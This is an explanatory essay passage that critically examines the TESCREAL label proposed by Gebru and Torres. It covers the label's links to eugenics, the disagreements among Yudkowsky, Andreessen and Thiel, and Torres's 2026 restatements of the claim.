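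The evidence linking transhumanism to eugenics is mixed. Julian Huxley, whose essay gave transhumanism its name, was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But Max More's modern version did not grow out of Huxley's circle, and the shared name is weak evidence of shared beliefs. Transhumanists more often reply that they want parents and adults to choose for themselves, whereas the old eugenicists sterilised people by force. That difference is important, but it doesn't rule out prejudice about which people are worth having.

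There is direct evidence of such prejudice. In 1996 Bostrom sent the Extropians mailing list a message that called black people less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He repudiated it and apologised in January 2023. Jaiswal notes that Gebru and Torres also point to the movements' preoccupation with IQ and to support for Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence. The preoccupation with IQ is easy to find among people who plan to produce wiser AI researchers through breeding or gene editing, but harder to find in the technical work on making AI do what people want. The paper's case is weakest where it infers the purpose of the whole enterprise from some members' opinions.

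One of the paper's arguments does not depend on this history. People can test a bridge or a medicine because they know what it is for. Gebru and Torres say that nobody can design adequate tests for a system meant to do anything, and they urge researchers to build systems with defined tasks. Huxley's biography is not evidence for this argument, and someone could accept it while rejecting every claim about eugenics.

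#### Whether overlap is agreement

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan defends effective altruists and rationalists against the label but grants that it helps outsiders notice assumptions that Silicon Valley rarely states. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will do much to determine the future, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would be struck by how much the two parties agree on, such as that voters should choose their rulers, and "liberal democracy" would be a useful name for these shared beliefs.

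The label "TESCREAL" does not predict a person's position on AI development. Yudkowsky wants to stop the development of superintelligence, while Andreessen compares slowing AI to murder. Brennan accuses Torres of treating the premises of a debate as a creed, so that anyone who accepts one idea in the TESCREAL bundle must accept them all. Effective altruists may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

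Like shared premises, funding did not guarantee agreement. In 2006, Thiel was one of Yudkowsky's first big donors. In lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he gave Yudkowsky as an example of the kind of person who might be the Antichrist, on the grounds that Yudkowsky wants to stop science.

A defender of the TESCREAL label can reply that groups with shared origins often have the most bitter disagreements, and that Torres and Gebru were explaining the origins of the race to build AGI rather than predicting people's opinions. Their paper concedes, in Jaiswal's summary, that not everyone working on AGI holds these views, but maintains that "TESCREAList ideologies drive the AGI race".

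The early history supports them up to a point. Some founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had learned from these circles to take superhuman AI seriously when most AI researchers thought the subject absurd. But ideology doesn't explain the race's present size well. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and Microsoft put billions into OpenAI for ordinary commercial reasons. Chinese companies joined the race without any known influence from the Extropians. The movements probably made the race start earlier, but once companies saw from chatbots that there was money in AI, they had enough reason to continue without the movements.

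### Torres's restatement of 2026

Torres has since put the claim more strongly. Torres's reference summary, *TESCREAL*, describes a single movement dating from the early 1990s, whose members believe that utopia will probably be impossible without AGI and that humanity must therefore build AGI as quickly as possible while keeping it under control. This description fits Yudkowsky in January 2000 rather well, but it no longer fits him, and it omits Bostrom's argument in *Astronomical Waste* for putting safety before speed.

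Torres could answer that Yudkowsky still hopes for a good superintelligence eventually, in which case the disagreement would be about timing. But most people arguing about AI want to know whether anyone should build superintelligence in the next few decades, and a category that groups people who say yes with people who say no is too broad to be useful for that question.

In the newsletter *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (9 November), Torres (2026) reduced longtermism to "libertarian (Extropian) transhumanism plus space expansionism" on a utilitarian foundation. Longtermism is related to Extropian transhumanism, but this definition is wrong. Extropians wanted individuals to remake themselves without asking permission. A utilitarian who counts all future people has a reason to restrict those individuals whenever their experiments endanger everybody else. That is roughly why More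 opposes the halt that Yudkowsky demands. Longtermism also doesn't require posthumans, since a billion years of ordinary people would matter for the same reason.

The newsletter's main evidence is a New York Times profile of Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. It reports that in 2007 he had just read *The Singularity Is Near* and told a friend that AI might surpass the human brain within their lifetimes. The profile also covers his involvement with effective altruism and rationalism and the influence of Yudkowsky's work. This is good evidence that ideas from the Singularity movement reached the future head of a leading AI company before he had any commercial interest in them.

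Torres had read the same book a year or so earlier. At first they were horrified and thought that perhaps nobody should develop such technologies, but the book persuaded them that progress was unstoppable. Ten years later they worked as a research assistant on Kurzweil's sequel. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) says they belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019. The same book helped produce the head of an AI company and the best-known critic of such companies, so a shared influence is not enough to predict what someone will go on to do.

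The TESCREAL label fits least well when Torres uses it for people who want the AI companies to stop. In *AI Safety, Explained* (September 2026), Torres credited the new prominence of AI safety to an apparently coordinated effort by "TESCREAL folks" to publicise the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic warning that AI could kill everyone. The activists may well have coordinated their publicity, as activists do, but a campaign against the AI companies is strange evidence for an ideology that is supposed to drive them forward. As Brennan points out, Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research. On that question, Torres is closer to Yudkowsky than Andreessen is.
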